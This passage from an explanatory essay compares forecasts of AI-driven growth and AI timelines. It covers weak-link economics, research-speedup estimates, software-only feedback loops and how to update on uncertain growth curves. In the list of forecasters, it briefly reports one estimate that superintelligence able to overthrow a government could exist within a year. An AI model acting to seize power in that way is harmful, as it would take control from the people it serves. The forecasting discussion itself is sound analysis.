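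Even if Karnofsky is right about the atoms, the calculation rules out only permanent exponential growth. An economy that adds 2% of its present size every year would be 165 times its present size after 8,200 years. The argument is a good reason not to regard 2% growth as a law of nature, but it is as consistent with a gradual slowdown as with explosive growth.

### How slow tasks hold back fast ones

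Suppose each experiment in a laboratory takes one day of computer work and one day at the bench. If AI speeds up the computer work tenfold, an experiment takes 1.1 days instead of 2, and the laboratory can do 82% more experiments. Even if the computer work took no time, each experiment would still need a day at the bench, so the laboratory could only double its output.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply this idea to the whole economy. (This is Chad Jones, who proposed the equation for research.) They call the slow tasks "weak links". How much these tasks matter depends on the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share *s* of GDP, and nothing else changes, GDP is multiplied by

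(1 ÷ (1 − *s*))^(*σ*/(1−*σ*)).

Jones and Tonetti prefer a *σ* of 0.3, which makes substitution difficult:

| Tasks at which AI becomes infinitely productive | Share of GDP | GDP multiplied by (*σ* = 0.3) | GDP multiplied by (*σ* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.009 | 1.02 |
| Cognitive work, taken as half of all labour | 33% | 1.19 | 1.5 |
| Nearly everything | 95% | 3.6 | 20 |

(They print 1.18 for the second row, apparently a rounding slip.)

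These gains are surprisingly small, partly because the calculation leaves output in the other tasks unchanged. If AI did all cognitive work, the people who used to do it could move to those other tasks. If they doubled the labour available there and were equally productive, the same model would give a gain of 48% instead of 19%, which is still far from explosive growth.

Faster machines therefore raise output much more if they also spread to new tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, their TFP growth up to 2023 would have been 87% lower, even with the same improvements in machines. This figure is uncertain because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to judge which tasks had been automated and when. In their main estimate, machines got better at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs.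 If ChatGPT overstated the pace of automation by a factor of two, that minimum falls to 0.1 percentage points.

In two simulations of the future, automation produces ideas, and ideas lead to more automation. In the first, machines keep improving at their historical pace across the economy. Growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than on the old trend. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

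The difference comes from a measure of increasing returns that plays much the same role as *p* in the opening example. It is 0.95 in the slow version and 2.06 in the fast one. At 0.95, growth eventually settles at 19% a year instead of exploding. A second method in the paper gives a value of about 0.98 for the slow version, which would more than double the final growth rate. But the economy takes so long to reach its final rate that the rate hardly affects a forecast for this century.

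The fast version already has growth of 4.2% in 2020, about double the actual rate, so its dates are too early. It is more useful for estimating how long an explosion might take once it begins. Growth accelerates in both versions, so the baseline is still super-exponential, but weak links slow the acceleration enough that growth looks exponential for decades.

### Fast technology with slower GDP growth

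Hammond expects an "intelligence explosion" and much faster science, but finds it hard to imagine GDP growing by 30% a year for long. In this account, AI is another general-purpose technology, which will increase the amount by which TFP rises each year. As businesses adopt AI, a series of S-curves will add up to a temporary burst of growth. The faster the burst, the sooner it will end, because gains such as curing cancer or automating an industry can be made only once.

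On Philippon's linear baseline, US TFP rises by 0.025 a year from about 3 in 2027. If AI slightly more than tripled that yearly gain, as the break around the 1930s did, TFP would grow by 2.8% in the first year and output per hour by about 4%, and both rates would then decline. For output per hour to grow by 30%, the yearly gain in TFP would have to be about 24 times today's. Hammond's conclusion therefore follows if AI resembles electricity. Davidson argues that it doesn't, because AI, unlike electric motors, could do research.

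Hammond also argues that GDP could miss much of the benefit. In a virtual world, someone could own a thousand cars for the price of the electricity, and GDP would fall if they stopped buying real ones. Producers also need buyers, who have only 24 hours a day to enjoy what they buy. This limit on time seems more likely to restrict growth after a period of great abundance than to prevent that abundance, since people have so far found ways to spend much higher incomes. But it means GDP growth could stay modest while technology changed daily life completely.

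### Current forecasts

The AI Futures Project, the research group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, expects a break very soon. On 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as AI that a company would rather rely on alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI. They also see a 35–65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

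They used several methods to date the AI researcher:

| What they extrapolated | How | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI's "research taste", or skill at choosing what to investigate | straight line | July or September 2027 |
| How much staff say AI speeds up their work | exponential | mid-2028 |
| Automation of research tasks at Anthropic | existing trend | late 2027 |
| Research speed-up for each point on the Epoch index | straight line through its rate of increase | July or December 2027 |
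| The group's full model, matched to METR's estimate of AI's current effect | feedback from automation | February 2027 |

The straight line through research taste gives an earlier date than the exponential through staff reports because the methods extrapolate different quantities and the target seems close on all of them. In the opening example, if the threshold were 1.5 instead of 100, the additive path would reach it in 5 years, the exponential in 4.1 and the fastest path in 3.3. The main risk in these forecasts is that the target is further away than it looks. The methods could also all be wrong at once, since several depend on METR's assessment of Anthropic or on what staff say about their own work.

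The AI Futures Project's dates have moved a lot. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that AI had progressed at about 65% of the pace in the scenario, an estimate they later revised to 75%. In April, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave even odds that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029. His version of the model gave less than a 4% chance that, by November, AI would be speeding up progress as much as METR's estimates imply. We should expect large revisions from forecasters who use a super-exponential curve, because their dates depend heavily on the current rate of progress, which is hard to measure.

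Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he doubts AI can speed up its own development so quickly (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026). His median date for full automation is 2040. He gives about a 20% chance that a rapid feedback loop will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's doubts are notable because his 2023 paper with Besiroglu found explosive growth hard to avoid once AI can replace human labour.

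Others fall between them or sound more alarmed:

- The AI researcher Paul Christiano, in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), gives a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow a government could exist within a year.
- Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence by 2030.
- Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.
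- Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, is sceptical of a sudden take-off, though he foresaw the rapid growth of solar power and batteries well before most people.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think people and organizations will change more slowly and so set the pace of AI's effects. They give no date. For example, AI might speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks a computer can check and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that AI agents wrote.

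### Disagreements about the curve and about the quantity

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about the shape of the growth curve. Both consider a "software-only singularity", in which AI keeps finding more efficient ways to do AI research with a fixed amount of computation and roughly fixed data. If the first doubling of efficiency takes a year and each later one takes 70% as long as the one before, ten doublings take a little over three years, compared with 26 years if each takes 20% longer than the one before. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to be confident that this feedback loop would continue for long.

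By contrast, Kapoor and colleagues could accept a very early date for capable AI without changing their forecast, because they are forecasting its effects on society. These are the main forecasts, with the quantity and baseline in each:

| | Quantity | Expected path |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI's ability to do research | super-exponential, with feedback from automation |
| Erdil | share of human work that AI can do | slower, limited by computation and data |
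| Davidson | world output, once AI can replace people | super-exponential |
| Jones and Tonetti | income per person | super-exponential, but slow for decades |
| Hammond | TFP and GDP | additive, on a steeper line |
| Kapoor and colleagues | AI's effects on society | limited by how fast organizations change |

The same AI system could fit several of these forecasts, because capability, research speed and output can rise by different amounts. If AI did all cognitive work instantly, a laboratory that now spends half its time at the bench would do twice as many experiments, while GDP would rise by 19% in Jones and Tonetti's simplest calculation.

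In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) criticizes the AI Futures Project for moving too easily between different quantities. METR's assessment covers the pace of AI research. An AI that excels at AI research might still need data from medicine, law or engineering before it could surpass experts in those fields, and the assessment doesn't show how long that would take.

Tadepalli also distinguishes the speed of a researcher from the speed of progress. In informal polls at Anthropic, staff reported that AI made their work up to 12 times as fast. Tadepalli calculates that if the speed-up were even sevenfold, Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was 40%, which implies that researchers work about 1.3 times as fast and that overall progress is only 10% to 12% faster.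 However, OpenAI asked them to compare current models with GPT-5.2, which was already useful, so the answers leave out some of AI's total effect.

Anthropic may also have given its researchers much more computation for experiments. Tadepalli estimates that doubling this computation beyond its usual growth would make progress 1.24 times as fast. Multiplying this by the effect implied by OpenAI's survey gives about 1.4, near the bottom of METR's range for the total acceleration. So Tadepalli's explanation could account for a small acceleration, but probably not for METR's central estimate of a doubling unless AI helped more than the survey suggests. Tadepalli expects that it did.

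A disagreement about whether growth is exponential or super-exponential can depend on which quantity is measured. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that people disagree about whether METR's time horizons grow super-exponentially as AI advances, and that the answer can change the forecast enormously. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. They assume that the speed-up minus 1 grows exponentially, so a programmer who works 1.5 times as fast with AI would later work 2, 3, 5 and then 9 times as fast. The speed-up minus 1 doubles at each step, but the programmer's speed grows super-exponentially, rising by 33%, then 50%, 67% and 80%.

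### Forecasting without knowing the curve

A forecaster should begin by choosing which quantity to forecast and what threshold it must reach. Mowshowitz lists six events that people might mean when they talk about AI timelines, including AI reaching a given capability, AI affecting the physical world and people losing the ability to change the outcome. Two forecasters who give different dates for different events may not disagree.

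The next step is to give each plausible curve a probability and work out what it implies for each date. With equal weight on the three main paths in the opening example, there is a one-third chance of reaching 100 within 10 years and a two-thirds chance within 47. These probabilities are more useful than the average time to reach 100, which is 349 years and not close to the time on any of the three paths.

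New data should then change the probabilities, but this may happen late. Suppose that a forecaster gives equal odds to the exponential path and the path with *p* at 2, and can measure the quantity with a typical error of 10%. The table shows what the latest measurement would do to those odds if it fell exactly on the faster path:

| Years elapsed | Exponential path | Faster path | Probability of the faster path | Years left until it reaches 100 |
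|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 50% | 8.9 |
| 3 | 1.35 | 1.43 | 54% | 6.9 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 2.00 | 87% | 4.9 |
| 6 | 1.82 | 2.50 | 99% | 3.9 |

After three years the forecaster has learned almost nothing. By the time the faster path looks likely, half of the time has gone.

Evidence about causes may arrive sooner. Researchers could test the software-only loop by holding computation fixed and measuring whether each gain in efficiency makes the next one easier. They could test for weak links by tracking which tasks still need people and how much of the total time those tasks take. Kapoor and colleagues plan to keep testing whether AI can do open-ended research, which is relevant to both questions.

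Some decisions have to be made before we know which baseline is right. Mowshowitz argues that a plan is bad if it assumes superintelligence won't arrive in 2027, or if it fails when superintelligence takes longer. Because the curve is so uncertain, this is sensible advice even for someone who considers 2027 unlikely. For example, a government could prepare to respond to dangerous AI next year without cancelling research that will take ten years to produce results.
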